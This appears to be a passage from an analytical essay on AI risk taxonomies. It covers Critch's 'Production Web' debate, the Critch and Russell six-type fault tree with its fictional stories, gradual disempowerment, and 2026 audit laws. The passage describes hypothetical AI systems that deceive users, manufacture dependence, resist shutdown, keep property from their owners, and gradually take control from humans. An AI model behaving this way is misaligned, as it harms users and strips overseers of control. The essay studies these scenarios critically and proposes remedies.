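Several AI alignment researchers disputed the story in the comments. Vanessa Kosoy thought it described ordinary misalignment, since the management assistants and automated organisations weren't pursuing the goals of the people who owned or used them. She agreed that a world with many AI systems could raise additional problems. For example, systems that each served a different user faithfully might still produce a result that was worse for all of them. But she didn't see this happening in Critch's stories.

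Paul Christiano asked what an individual company would decide, and why an automated chief executive aligned with the shareholders would maximize production. He argued that an aligned company could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce just as efficiently, while using the proceeds for whatever its shareholders wanted. If the board was worried, the chief executive could explain the situation to them. If oxygen was running out, it could work as hard to secure oxygen as other machines were working to build factories. Christiano wanted Critch to explain how the goal of benefiting shareholders disappears if every machine involved has that goal.

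Critch replied that the boards themselves give the order. At first, each automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, whose advice keeps its decisions closer to what the board wants. The board then realises that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the chief executive to act without consulting it. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that they all stopped doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. He concluded that the underlying failure is in bargaining between companies, and that each chief executive is doing roughly what its own board asked.

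He also objected that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can matter. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. This is a good reason not to round "almost aligned" up to "aligned". But the calculation applies to a series of decisions only if each decision compounds the errors of the last, and Christiano could reply that a well-aligned system would help its owners notice and correct errors.

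Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants was "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He gave the example of a system that takes your property and won't return it when you ask. If only daily checks can prevent this, he thought, the system is misaligned, and alignment research exists to prevent this kind of behaviour. Critch had said he would call the companies in his story "imperfectly aligned", though he was happy to use "misaligned" for the sake of the discussion.

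Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work the board meetings involve. If a small team can keep the system on course in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, but if doing so takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

### What it costs to look after people

Even a perfectly loyal system might lose to its competitors if looking after people were expensive. Christiano thought it would be very cheap. Suppose that the average participant in the economy reinvests 99 percent of its resources, and that you reinvest only 95 percent and spend the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, you would have lost about half of your share of it. The loss could be smaller still. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested,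 yours grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

which means that you lose about 31 percent of your share. Taxes and wars, he added, typically move far more wealth around than this.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried more about the early years, when a group that ignores human values might gain influence quickly. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values, one of which develops a subculture that cares mostly about efficiency and power. The subculture makes its host culture more productive, but so gradually that no leader calls for a discussion of the change. By the time the other culture feels threatened, its easiest response is to copy the subculture. The parts of each culture in charge of production then cooperate with each other better than the two cultures as a whole do.

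Christiano asked why producers would cooperate with each other. If the US and China both have companies that make widgets, a US company that shares its methods freely with Chinese rivals will do worse than one that sells its methods. So producers that cooperate this way should lose out to competitors. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But two companies run entirely for their human shareholders could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why producers that ignore human values would win.

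Carl Shulman, siding with Christiano, argued that a handful of powerful states already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for much less serious reasons than imminent extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these states' leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. Shulman thought the situation was more like avoiding nuclear war, where leaders have strong reasons to protect themselves, than like cutting carbon emissions. A commenter answered with a version of the flash war in which both sides' AI systems are loyal but overestimate their own military judgment, and sincerely convince their leaders to make threats that end in disaster. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to have such a role should be good at forecasting this risk.

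Critch thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their AI this century until humanity went extinct, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single actor would take over the world. These were personal estimates, and neither he nor Shulman had data that could settle the matter.

Critch's argument works without badly misaligned systems only if companies gain so much from reducing oversight that their rivals have to follow, neither the companies nor their governments agree on a limit, and the damage builds up without anyone correcting it in time. Christiano and Kosoy's position depends on it being possible to build a system that remains loyal when its owners stop checking and is cheap enough that companies will use it. To rule out the disaster altogether, they also need something like Shulman's assumption that leaders will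 act on an honest warning.

Rohin Shah, writing for the Alignment Newsletter, took a position between the two. He thought the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that greatly reducing either one would make it no longer very plausible. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do more good by working on alignment, whereas Critch thought that most of them were already doing so and that more should study cooperation.

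Christiano seems to be right about the original text, in which the companies have opaque objectives of their own and do nothing to save their shareholders. The version Critch gave in the comments is more convincing because it includes the decisions that Christiano asked for. But the boards making these decisions had been warned, which makes it harder to say that no one was responsible. Each board's degree of responsibility might be small by Chockler and Halpern's measure, yet each one knew it was giving up some control over its company. An accountability-based taxonomy that puts the whole disaster under diffusion of responsibility, because the boards didn't act as a group, leaves out that knowledge.

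Critch quotes a 2020 blog post by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts that describes the same difficulty for a single businessman, Bob. He chooses an AI strategy that makes his business thrive while the AI gains control of the distant future. Grace argues that this outcome requires both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange borderline case. Classifying Bob's story as only misuse or only misalignment would therefore leave out one of its two causes.

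### From "maximizing production" to imitating executives

In Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling of the Production Web, each company pursues a vague combination of profit, size, market share and social status instead of "maximizing production". The software learned these aims by imitating the decisions of human business leaders. The early management assistants now recommend decisions that also bring the managers good publicity and useful contacts.

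The new version also makes the handover to machines look more attractive. Average quality of life improves in almost every country. Some companies idealistically insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their competitors' prices. The automated companies become harmful so gradually that the characters struggle to notice. The ending is less certain than in 2021 because humanity still has to decide when and how to stop the companies physically. At best, this leads to decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. At worst, humanity goes to war with the companies or dies before it can organise a defence.

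Critch and Russell summarise the story in four steps. AI spreads while it is still helping its users. Competition then leads people to hand over control, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with one another. People can't agree on when to slow down or stop. Once the automated companies can supply all of one another's needs, they have no economic reason to protect human well-being.

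The change gives a better answer to Christiano's question about why any company would have such an objective. "Maximizing production" sounds like a goal that no shareholder would choose. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, accordingly classed the original story as a case in which developers train AI on a badly chosen objective, and thought that objective further from human wishes than those in Christiano's own failure stories. Real executives pursue profit and market share, and real boards reward them for it. These aims can conflict with shareholders' interests even without AI. A commenter on the 2021 post had already pointed out that a company can raise the value of a shareholder's stock by poisoning the town where that shareholder lives.

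But the main objection still applies. Business leaders care about market share, but they also want to stay alive and want their children to outlive them. Software that had learned everything they wanted would therefore protect the oxygen supply. If it learned only the preferences they tend to show at work, it missed most of what matters to them and is still misaligned. Critch and Russell themselves write that the companies' objectives turn out to be "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence", and near the end they refer to the companies' "production objectives", as in the 2021 version.

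The revision does change the source of the harmful goals. In the 2021 version they came from a training process whose results nobody understood, whereas in the 2023 version the machines copy them from people and the habits that businesses already reward. This gives investigators more human decisions to examine, such as the choice to train on executives' behaviour alone. It also makes the disaster look more like an extension of something familiar. Critch and Russell compare the automated companies to the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

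### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, extended this kind of argument from the economy to culture and the state. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of what these people do, institutions have less reason to look after them. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in others, for example when automated companies use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose their influence in this way without any AI system plotting to take it.

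This adds to the problem of responsibility because people would also be losing their power to hold companies and governments to account through courts, elections and strikes, a loss only implied in the Production Web. At the start, a court might still be able to identify and question the person behind each decision. By the end, the records could still show who did what, but there might be nobody left who could act on them. An investigation would therefore have to begin while the damage was still small, when the people responsible could most easily deny that anything bad had happened.

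The critics repeat much of the argument from 2021. One of them wrote in an online discussion that the problem would not threaten humanity's existence if each AI system reliably served an individual person. People could then ask their AI advisers where different forms of government were likely to lead. The critic conceded that things would go badly if people aligned all AI systems with institutions, for example with a non-profit's mission. So it matters greatly whose wishes developers build a system to follow. An automated chief executive built to serve "the company" may have no reason to save the company's owners, and whoever chose that goal arguably deserves some of the blame.

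Larsen made a different complaint in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a collection of short posts. He thinks that "gradual disempowerment" conflates several scenarios, only some of which make sense, and that their solutions are mostly unrelated.

If Larsen is right, the same objection applies to diffusion of responsibility, which covers both a stock-market crash and the slow replacement of humanity. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too quickly. They didn't need to decide who was to blame, because everyone agreed that the prices had been wrong and that a few minutes' delay would do little harm. The boards in the Production Web never reach a similar point of agreement that something has gone wrong. Their companies are profitable and their customers are satisfied for years, and any company that pauses alone loses its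 business to the others.

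## 2023: the six types of the Critch and Russell taxonomy

The tree that Critch and Russell published in June 2023 covers AI technology that has led to harm on the scale of a whole society. This includes damage to a large system, such as finance or a global supply chain, and harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. Human extinction and a long decline in international trade both qualify. The scope is much broader than that of Critch and Krueger's tree, which covers only technology that humanity can neither stop nor survive.

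The root of a fault tree is the event to avoid, such as the accidental launch of a missile. Each branch checks a condition, usually whether a part is working, but sometimes the surrounding temperature or whether someone is testing the system. Critch and Russell keep this structure but apply it to the people who made the technology. They ask five questions and stop at the first "no".

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
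|---|---|
| 1. Does one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, bear primary accountability for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| 2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| 3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| 4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference |
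| 5. Do they act primarily on behalf of a government? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |
| (The answer to all five is yes) | Type 6: state weaponization |

None of the questions is about what the AI system was trying to do.

### Why each case has exactly one type

Five yes-or-no answers can combine in 32 ways. Type 1 covers the 16 combinations that begin with "no", Type 2 covers the 8 that begin with "yes, no", Type 3 covers 4, Type 4 covers 2, and Types 5 and 6 cover one each. Each combination belongs to exactly one type, so the tree is exhaustive and its types are mutually exclusive.

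The order of the questions keeps the types from overlapping. A company that expects its chatbot to stay small presumably also expects no substantial risk to society and intends no harm, so it would answer "no" to Questions 2, 3 and 4. Without an order, its case would belong to three types, but Critch and Russell stop at the first "no", so it belongs only to Type 2.

The order of the questions has some odd results. Suppose a swindler releases a program to empty a few hundred bank accounts, and it spreads until a national bank collapses. He meant to do harm, but he expected no major impact on society, so his case is Type 2 and the question about intent never comes up. Or suppose thousands of strangers, with no organiser, each add something to a shared program in order to hurt people. Their case is Type 1, despite their intent. Someone more interested in malice could ask about intent first and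 get an equally exhaustive tree that sorts the cases differently.

Critch and Russell call Type 1 a "hedge" in case the other five types are not exhaustive. Questions 2 to 5 may have no answer if the creators don't share any expectations or intentions, which is the problem Critch and Russell found in Yampolskiy's table. Asking about unity first puts those cases in Type 1. This makes Type 1 a little like an "Other" category, but unlike most such categories, it has its own stories and remedies.

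### Type 1: oversight of the whole "algorithmic economy"

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng had recently called for more concrete accounts of how AI could cause harm, and Critch and Russell illustrate most of their types with short fictional stories. The two stories for Type 1 are the Production Web and "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", which is about crime and unemployment.

Scientists develop an algorithm that answers questions about a person from any data that is free or for sale, such as CVs, social media posts and shopping histories. Anyone can use it, and employers start asking it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts and regulators try to ban this on privacy grounds but struggle to build a case against using publicly available information. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and more of them steal to meet their basic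 needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Unemployment predicts property crime, so the algorithm directs officers towards the unemployed. People discuss the arrests on social media, the algorithm learns from the posts, and those arrested find it even harder to get a job.

The case stops at Question 1 because the scientists, the employers and the police each contributed part of the cycle. But Question 1 is about who *created* the technology, and the scientists did that. If they had expected little to come of their work, someone applying the question literally could move on to Question 2 and classify the story as Type 2. Critch and Russell's summary of Type 1 mentions the technology's "creation or use", which fits the story better than the wording of the question.

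No employer or police officer in the story can see the whole cycle, so Critch and Russell want institutions that can. They compare algorithms to food, where a trace of lead goes unnoticed in a single meal but can damage the minds of a whole population over years. To prevent such harm, the US Food and Drug Administration tests and classifies products, and shops must keep legible records. Algorithms would need a similar classification system, which Critch and Russell suggest might build on UML, a standard language for diagramming computer systems and the people who work with them. Companies would also report their use of computing power, much as they already report their use of money and controlled substances.

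Company reports would not be enough, because the harm comes from interactions between the companies' systems. One or more institutions would monitor the "algorithmic economy", meaning the behaviour of algorithms worldwide, and assess whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it. Critch and Russell leave open whether the results should go to the public, government agencies, an international non-governmental organisation or a professional standards body. They also warn that rules in only some places may just push harmful algorithms to operate elsewhere.

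This is the least developed of their remedies. They think it will probably need a new discipline combining control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory, so even a government that wanted to set up such an institution would not yet know what its staff should measure.

### Type 2: limits on impact

In "Hate Speech Leak", researchers at a social media company train a text generator to produce examples of hate speech for testing a detection tool. The generator's hateful arguments are quite creative, which helps the company build a very good detector. The collection of examples then accidentally leaks onto the internet, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse its sentences as "scientifically proven insults".

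A single company made the generator, so the answer to Question 1 is yes. The company didn't expect its test material to affect the public, so the answer to Question 2 is no. The second answer depends on whether the question is about the generator or the detector, since the company may well have expected the detector to have a major impact.

In the other story, "The Indulging Advice Bot", developers test a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. After six months, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so the developers put a free version online that works without an internet connection. Soon more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to "get some distance" from whatever is causing their stress. This did no harm in the trial, which had not recruited whole groups of friends. But when several friends get the same advice,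 they take it more seriously, and groups of them leave their jobs or colleges together. Unemployment rises and public education suffers. The developers had expected far fewer users, so the case stops at Question 2.

For Type 2, Critch and Russell propose professional standards that encourage developers to anticipate such outcomes, and AI systems that limit their own impact. For example, designers could bar an advice bot from influencing the unemployment rate. The bot could use its own model of the world to predict the effects of its advice before giving it. Or a trusted outside source could measure the effects and signal the bot to keep within bounds, without having to explain why. Critch and Russell acknowledge that these methods were preliminary and that nobody had applied them to language systems.

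They also propose "scope sensitivity", which means that a system should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running. A bot can safely suggest that one person go to Central Park for lunch, but if a million copies do so at the same time, the park will be too crowded for anyone to enjoy. To avoid this, each copy needs at least a rough idea of how many others exist, so the copies have to communicate, perhaps through human overseers. People could download the Indulging Advice Bot and run it offline, where its copies could not communicate. Its developers would have had to give up the offline version or make every copy as cautious as if millions of others were running.

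### Type 3: measuring benefit instead of use

In the Type 3 stories, the creators intend a large impact, but it turns out to be harmful. In one, a company with more than a billion users releases "The Cynical Email Helper", which drafts replies and privately explains each draft to the user. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the helper suggests asking to arrive at nine. It reminds the user of an earlier meeting with Kevin and adds that there's no need to mention this to Julia because she might be jealous.

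The helper learns from which drafts people send, and people send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous. So it gradually gives more advice that encourages secrecy and fear of causing offence. By the time everyone notices the pattern, years later, many people have become anxious about writing to one another and quick to take offence. The creators measured how much people used the tool, and wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email.

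"The Corrupt Mediator" describes the same flaw in a product used by governments. A company called Mediation.AI sells software that helps large institutions negotiate, and neighbouring countries use it for laws and treaties. The software learns to keep its users engaged by settling the small disputes that trouble individual officials, while the agreements between their governments become so complicated that nobody can manage them without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

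Both cases pass Question 2. Critch and Russell don't state what either company expected, but a firm that adds a feature for a billion users, or sells treaty software to governments, can hardly expect a small effect. Both cases stop at Question 3 because neither story includes anyone who foresaw the danger.

The advice bot's developers also relied on a poor measure, asking individual users whether they were satisfied. Better measurement could therefore help with both types. The main difference from the email helper's case is that the bot's developers underestimated how many people would use their product, so limiting the number of users would be a much more natural remedy for the bot.

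Critch and Russell write that a system that learns from feedback or engagement may deceive users into thinking it is more helpful than it is, create new problems so that users rely on it more ("racketeering"), or prevent users from turning it off. As a partial remedy, Critch and Russell suggest designing the system to play an *assistance game*, a two-player game between a human and an AI system in which the system's objective is to serve the human's preferences. The system doesn't know these preferences at the start and learns about them from what the human does.

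An email helper designed this way would treat a sent message as evidence about what the user wanted, not as a success in itself. Frightening or deceiving the user would be a poor strategy because it would distort that evidence. Staying switched on against the user's interests would be a poor strategy for similar reasons.

The method can still fail if the designers specify the game wrongly. In its simplest form, it doesn't deal with technology that changes what people want, as the email helper does when it makes them more suspicious. It also involves only one user. Critch and Russell think protecting society would take a game with at least four players (the system, its creators, its users and some representation of everyone else), but they don't say how to design one.

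### Types 4 to 6: harm that the creators foresee or want

In a Type 4 case, the creators expect a substantial risk of harm and don't want the harm, but go ahead for another goal, such as profit or influence. Critch and Russell's examples include pollution, misinformation and mental illness. Better safety methods won't help if companies are free to ignore them, so Critch and Russell want to make them worldwide industry standards. Companies with many users might have to record how their products affect people's well-being, and outsiders would continually examine the companies, as they do food and drug makers.

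Such an audit can succeed only if someone understands the software. In the paper's only Type 4 story, "Harmful A/B Testing", the auditors find no fault because the company's system is too opaque. Critch and Russell therefore recommend research on models whose workings people can interpret. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers should build understandable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

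Type 5 has no stories, because Critch and Russell think it is easy enough to imagine criminals using AI to cause harm. They mention someone adapting delivery drone software so that the drones carry explosives, and someone changing a therapy program's goal to causing trauma. Most of their discussion is about how to stop people from modifying programs in this way.

Suppose researchers want to release a tool that describes photographs, but don't want anyone to use it to target or study individuals. They could train it only on pictures without people, but it might still work on pictures of people. A better approach is to train a second, simpler program to recognize unacceptable pictures, and to release the two as a package that describes a picture only if it passes this check. A hacker could still take the package apart and run the describing program by itself, so the researchers would also *obfuscate*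 the package, scrambling its code so that it works as before but is very hard to take apart. Critch and Russell note that attackers have usually broken such methods eventually. They are more hopeful about recent cryptographic techniques with a rigorous theory behind them, but these were too inefficient to be practical in 2023.

Type 6 has no stories either. Critch and Russell discuss the idea that countries could settle wars by having drones fight each other without human casualties. They think this would be a great improvement on present warfare if it went no further, but they also think the same technology is not far from being able to kill people on a mass scale. Computer scientists could refuse to design lethal autonomous weapons. Critch and Russell also ask whether computer scientists could make war less attractive, though they admit this may be a long shot.

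One of Critch and Russell's ideas is an AI mediator called Medi. In a research exercise, Bob plays a video game without knowing its goal. Alice, on the other side of the world, knows the goal but can't reach the controls. She can write messages to Bob or send him ones that Medi suggests. The team's result is Bob's score in the game minus a penalty for the messages Alice writes herself, which represents her time and attention. If researchers could train Medi to do well at this, they might go on to versions in which Alice and Bob have different goals and Medi proposes contracts between them.

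Medi would eventually do much the same job as the Corrupt Mediator, so this remedy for Type 6 could become a Type 3 disaster. But Medi's designers score it by whether Bob achieves the goal, whereas the company in the story rewarded its software for keeping officials engaged. Critch and Russell also see a problem that better scoring may not fix. If Alice and Bob have different beliefs, the deal they both find most attractive may go badly for Bob, just as two people can both like a bet that only one of them can win. A mediator that refuses to propose such deals is fairer to Bob, but he may then leave the talks.

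Question 4 is also broader than the names of these types suggest. Critch and Russell ask whether the creators intend to harm *anyone*, not whether they intend the disaster that occurs. Suppose an army knows that its air-defence system is risky and intends it only to shoot down enemy aircraft, but a fault makes it start a war. The answer to all five questions is yes, so this accident is Type 6.

### Reporting and audits in late 2026

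Governments have begun to adopt versions of two of these remedies. Critch and Russell cited an April 2023 proposal by Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, who told a US Senate committee that companies should have to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. President Biden imposed similar reporting requirements by executive order that October, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

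The European Union now has something close to what Matheny wanted. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching a threshold of training computation, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the Commission's guidance. These are calculations with decimal numbers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Matheny's. Developers can give notice before training ends because they have to allocate computing power in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

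New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must register with the state by that date, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. They register as companies and don't have to register each training run.

Both laws help officials find out who is building the largest models. Neither duty would give them information about how these models interact with one another after release, which Critch and Russell wanted to monitor. An algorithm like the one in "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" might also use far too little computation to reach either threshold.

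Compulsory outside audits are further off. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law requiring them (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits don't begin until 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Bramwell objected that the auditing profession the law describes doesn't exist yet (*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026).

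In September 2026, California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how. They don't require any developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. The laws bar auditors whose financial or other interests could reasonably impair their objectivity. Even so, evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a state legislator behind both laws described this as a possible conflict of interest.

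As of late November 2026, no federal law required such audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But as introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own audit requirements. One of the bill's two authors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

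The Illinois audits will examine developers' safety practices under a law that is mainly about catastrophic risks. Critch and Russell had in mind examining what a product does to its users. A company with excellent protection against bioweapons could pass the Illinois kind of audit even if its email helper was making a billion people anxious.

### What happened to the ARCHES categories

Most of the six types have a predecessor in the tree that Critch and Krueger published in 2020.

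| 2023 type | Nearest 2020 category | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Uncoordinated development | Includes damage that people can reverse, such as a market crash |
| Type 2: bigger than expected | Unrecognized prepotence | Also includes leaks from a laboratory |
| Type 3: worse than expected | Unrecognized misalignment | The harm need not threaten human survival |
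| Type 4: willful indifference | Voluntary deployment, out of indifference | Now a separate type |
| Type 5: criminal weaponization | Voluntary deployment, out of malice | Includes tools that criminals adapt |
| Type 6: state weaponization | Voluntary deployment, out of malice | Includes civil war and law enforcement |

Involuntary deployment, in which developers lose control of a system they know to be dangerous, no longer has its own category. Critch and Russell list a "lab leak" under Type 2, which makes sense if the developers never expected the system to leave the laboratory. But careful researchers studying a dangerous system may well expect a major impact and a substantial risk if it escapes. If that counts as a "yes" to Questions 2 and 3, and they answer Question 4 by saying they intend no harm, their case becomes willful indifference. That would be unfair to people who were studying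 the system to make it safer. To avoid this, Questions 2 and 3 have to be about what the creators expect to happen, given their precautions, rather than what the system could do if it escaped.

The tree also no longer has a separate category for confused developers, who release a deadly system because a bad moral argument persuaded them to. If they believed the release was safe, they now belong under Type 3. If they believed some people's deaths were acceptable, they belong under Type 4. If they believed humanity ought to die, they intend harm and count as criminals under Type 5, along with terrorists. The remedies for Type 5 would do little to stop them, since obfuscating a program doesn't protect it from the people who wrote it.

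### Creators and users

Critch and Russell's questions are about the people who *create* a technology, but in both of their examples for Type 5, criminals adapt something that other people made. The company that wrote the delivery software did not intend to harm anyone. If an investigator treats the company as the creator, the case is not Type 5. It could be Type 2, which includes the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". It could also be Type 3 if the company expected a large and beneficial impact, or Type 4 if it knew that criminals were likely to adapt the software and released it anyway.

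The best reply is that whoever turns a tool into a weapon has created a new technology. Critch and Russell's summary of Type 5 supports this, since it describes criminals who "create AI to intentionally inflict harms". On this reading, the criminals created a flying bomb from the delivery system that the company had created. Laws don't always limit the role of creator to those who write the code. The EU's definition of a "provider", as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a body that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name.

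But this reply doesn't work for someone who uses a tool without modifying it. A terrorist who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a weapon hasn't created any AI. The case could be Type 5 only if "creators" included users, which isn't what the word means in the rest of the tree.

A practical solution is to go through the questions twice, once for the developer and once for the user. The terrorist would be in Type 5, and the developer might be in Type 3 or Type 4, depending on what it expected. The disaster would then have two types, so the categories would no longer be mutually exclusive for disasters, but each group that contributed would still have only one type. This also fits the remedies better, since police and stronger safeguards might stop the terrorist, while a regulator could deal with a developer that had ignored the risk.

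### "Major" impact and "substantial" risk

Critch and Russell give no threshold for a major impact or a substantial risk, but some legislators have been more precise. New York's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. The AI company Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with similar figures. Under that bill, the government could ask a judge to block a model only if the foreseeable harm exceeded those figures, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

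One defense of the vaguer words is that a taxonomy using New York's legal definition would leave out the growing unemployment, decline in trade and widespread fear of email in Critch and Russell's stories, because none of these is a single incident. Drawing attention to slow and widespread harm was one of the reasons for having such a taxonomy.

The lack of a threshold for "substantial" risk doesn't leave gaps in the tree either, since every case falls on one side or the other wherever the threshold is set. But two people can set it at different levels and disagree about who is to blame. Suppose a company's own forecast gives its product a 2 percent chance of causing a recession, and the recession happens. If 2 percent is substantial, this is willful indifference. If it isn't, the company made an honest mistake, which is the answer it has an obvious reason to prefer.

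The size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, which few would call insubstantial. Anyone who uses the tree to judge real companies should therefore choose thresholds for both in advance.

### A company that doesn't agree with itself

The questions also rely on the assumption that a unified group has one set of expectations. Critch and Krueger suggested counting divided teams as uncoordinated. If the same applied to a divided company, its case would be Type 1, but the board would still benefit from ignoring its engineers.

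Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 4 suggests a better answer. They write that even if some employees detect a risk, it may be hard to change course when the company is already making a lot of money. In their story, the concerned employees complain, but it never seems to be a convenient time to act. Critch and Russell classify this as willful indifference by the company, even though the employees and their managers clearly disagreed. They seem to base the classification on what the people with the power to stop the project had heard, not on what everyone at the company believed.

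*No One to Blame* gives some support to reserving Type 1 for harm that arises between groups. It rates diffusion of responsibility *within* an organisation as a problem that existing organisations can solve in practice by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking it. It rates diffusion *between* organisations as harder to solve, because tracing responsibility through a supply chain would need new arrangements.

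The case is harder if a company's engineers saw the danger and told nobody. The people who could have stopped the product expected no harm, so the case would be Type 2 or Type 3. The usual remedies for those types are technical, but this company needed a way for its engineers to report the danger without risking their jobs. Better predictions would not have helped, because the engineers had already foreseen the harm.

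## Willful indifference since 2023: legal standards and court cases

In "Harmful A/B Testing", Critch and Russell's only story about willful indifference, a company called X-corp lets software change its product by testing different settings on users and keeping the ones that attract more of them. The software learns that X-corp grows fastest when users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. The more people use the tools, the more everyone else needs them, and X-corp earns a lot of money.

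Some employees complain that X-corp has no adequate way to check whether the testing benefits its users. One of them gets an outside non-profit to audit the company's use of AI, but the auditors can't work out what the software has learned. No regulation requires X-corp to make the software intelligible, and opponents of the audit argue that nobody has the technology to do that. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

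Type 4 requires that the creators expected a substantial risk to society but didn't intend harm. The tree has no separate question about whether they went ahead despite the risk, because it starts with harm that has already happened.

X-corp's managers don't fit this description perfectly, because their employees never told them that the software was harming people, only that nobody was checking. The managers could say they had no expectation either way, and the software was too opaque for anyone to prove that they should have had one. The more understandable models that Critch and Russell recommend would help, since the auditors needed to understand the software to show that it harmed anyone. But the auditors could also have found out what the managers had heard by reading the employees' complaints in the company's email.

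### Four grades of fault

Criminal courts have long had to distinguish between people who wanted a harm, foresaw it or overlooked it. The *Model Penal Code*, a set of criminal laws that the American Law Institute drafted for US legislatures to adopt, has four grades of fault. These were meant to replace older terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" that had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*.

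| Grade of fault | What it means for someone who causes a harm | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm was the person's conscious object | Type 5 or 6 |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the harm was practically certain | Type 4 |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Type 4 |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, but wasn't | Type 2 or 3 |
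| (None of these) | The person couldn't reasonably have foreseen the risk, or had good reason to take it | Type 2 or 3 if unforeseen, Type 4 if foreseen |

For recklessness and negligence, the person's behaviour must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done.

The types are coarser than the grades. Type 4 covers both a company that was practically certain its product would kill people and one that took a 10 percent chance that it would. Types 2 and 3 don't distinguish a company that should have seen the danger from one that could not have.

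A bigger difference is that the *Model Penal Code* requires the risk to be "unjustifiable", which Critch and Russell's questions don't ask about. Suppose that an epidemic will almost certainly kill 20,000 people before a health ministry can train enough staff to distribute a scarce drug. The ministry has built an AI system that could distribute it now, but its experts think the system has a one-in-ten chance of failing and causing 5,000 deaths. The ministry uses the system, and it fails. Since the ministry expected a substantial risk and intended no harm, the tree classifies this as willful indifference. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the ministry probably wasn't reckless, because it was reasonable to accept an expected loss of 500 lives to avoid 20,000 deaths.

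Counting only the net risk, after subtracting the benefits, wouldn't solve the problem. The ministry would then have expected no substantial risk, and its case would be Type 3, "worse than expected", even though its experts had predicted this failure. Any company that believed strongly enough in its product's benefits could also avoid a Type 4 classification.

Leaving justification out has some merit, because almost everyone who takes a known risk believes they have a good reason, including AI companies that warn of catastrophe while building more powerful systems. If creators could judge their own reasons, hardly anyone would count as willfully indifferent. A criminal court avoids this problem by comparing the defendant with a law-abiding person in the same situation. Investigators using the tree could similarly ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew what the creators knew would have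 accepted the risk. The answer would affect the choice of remedy, since the health ministry needed a better system and X-corp needed somebody who could overrule its managers.

### Companies that would rather not know

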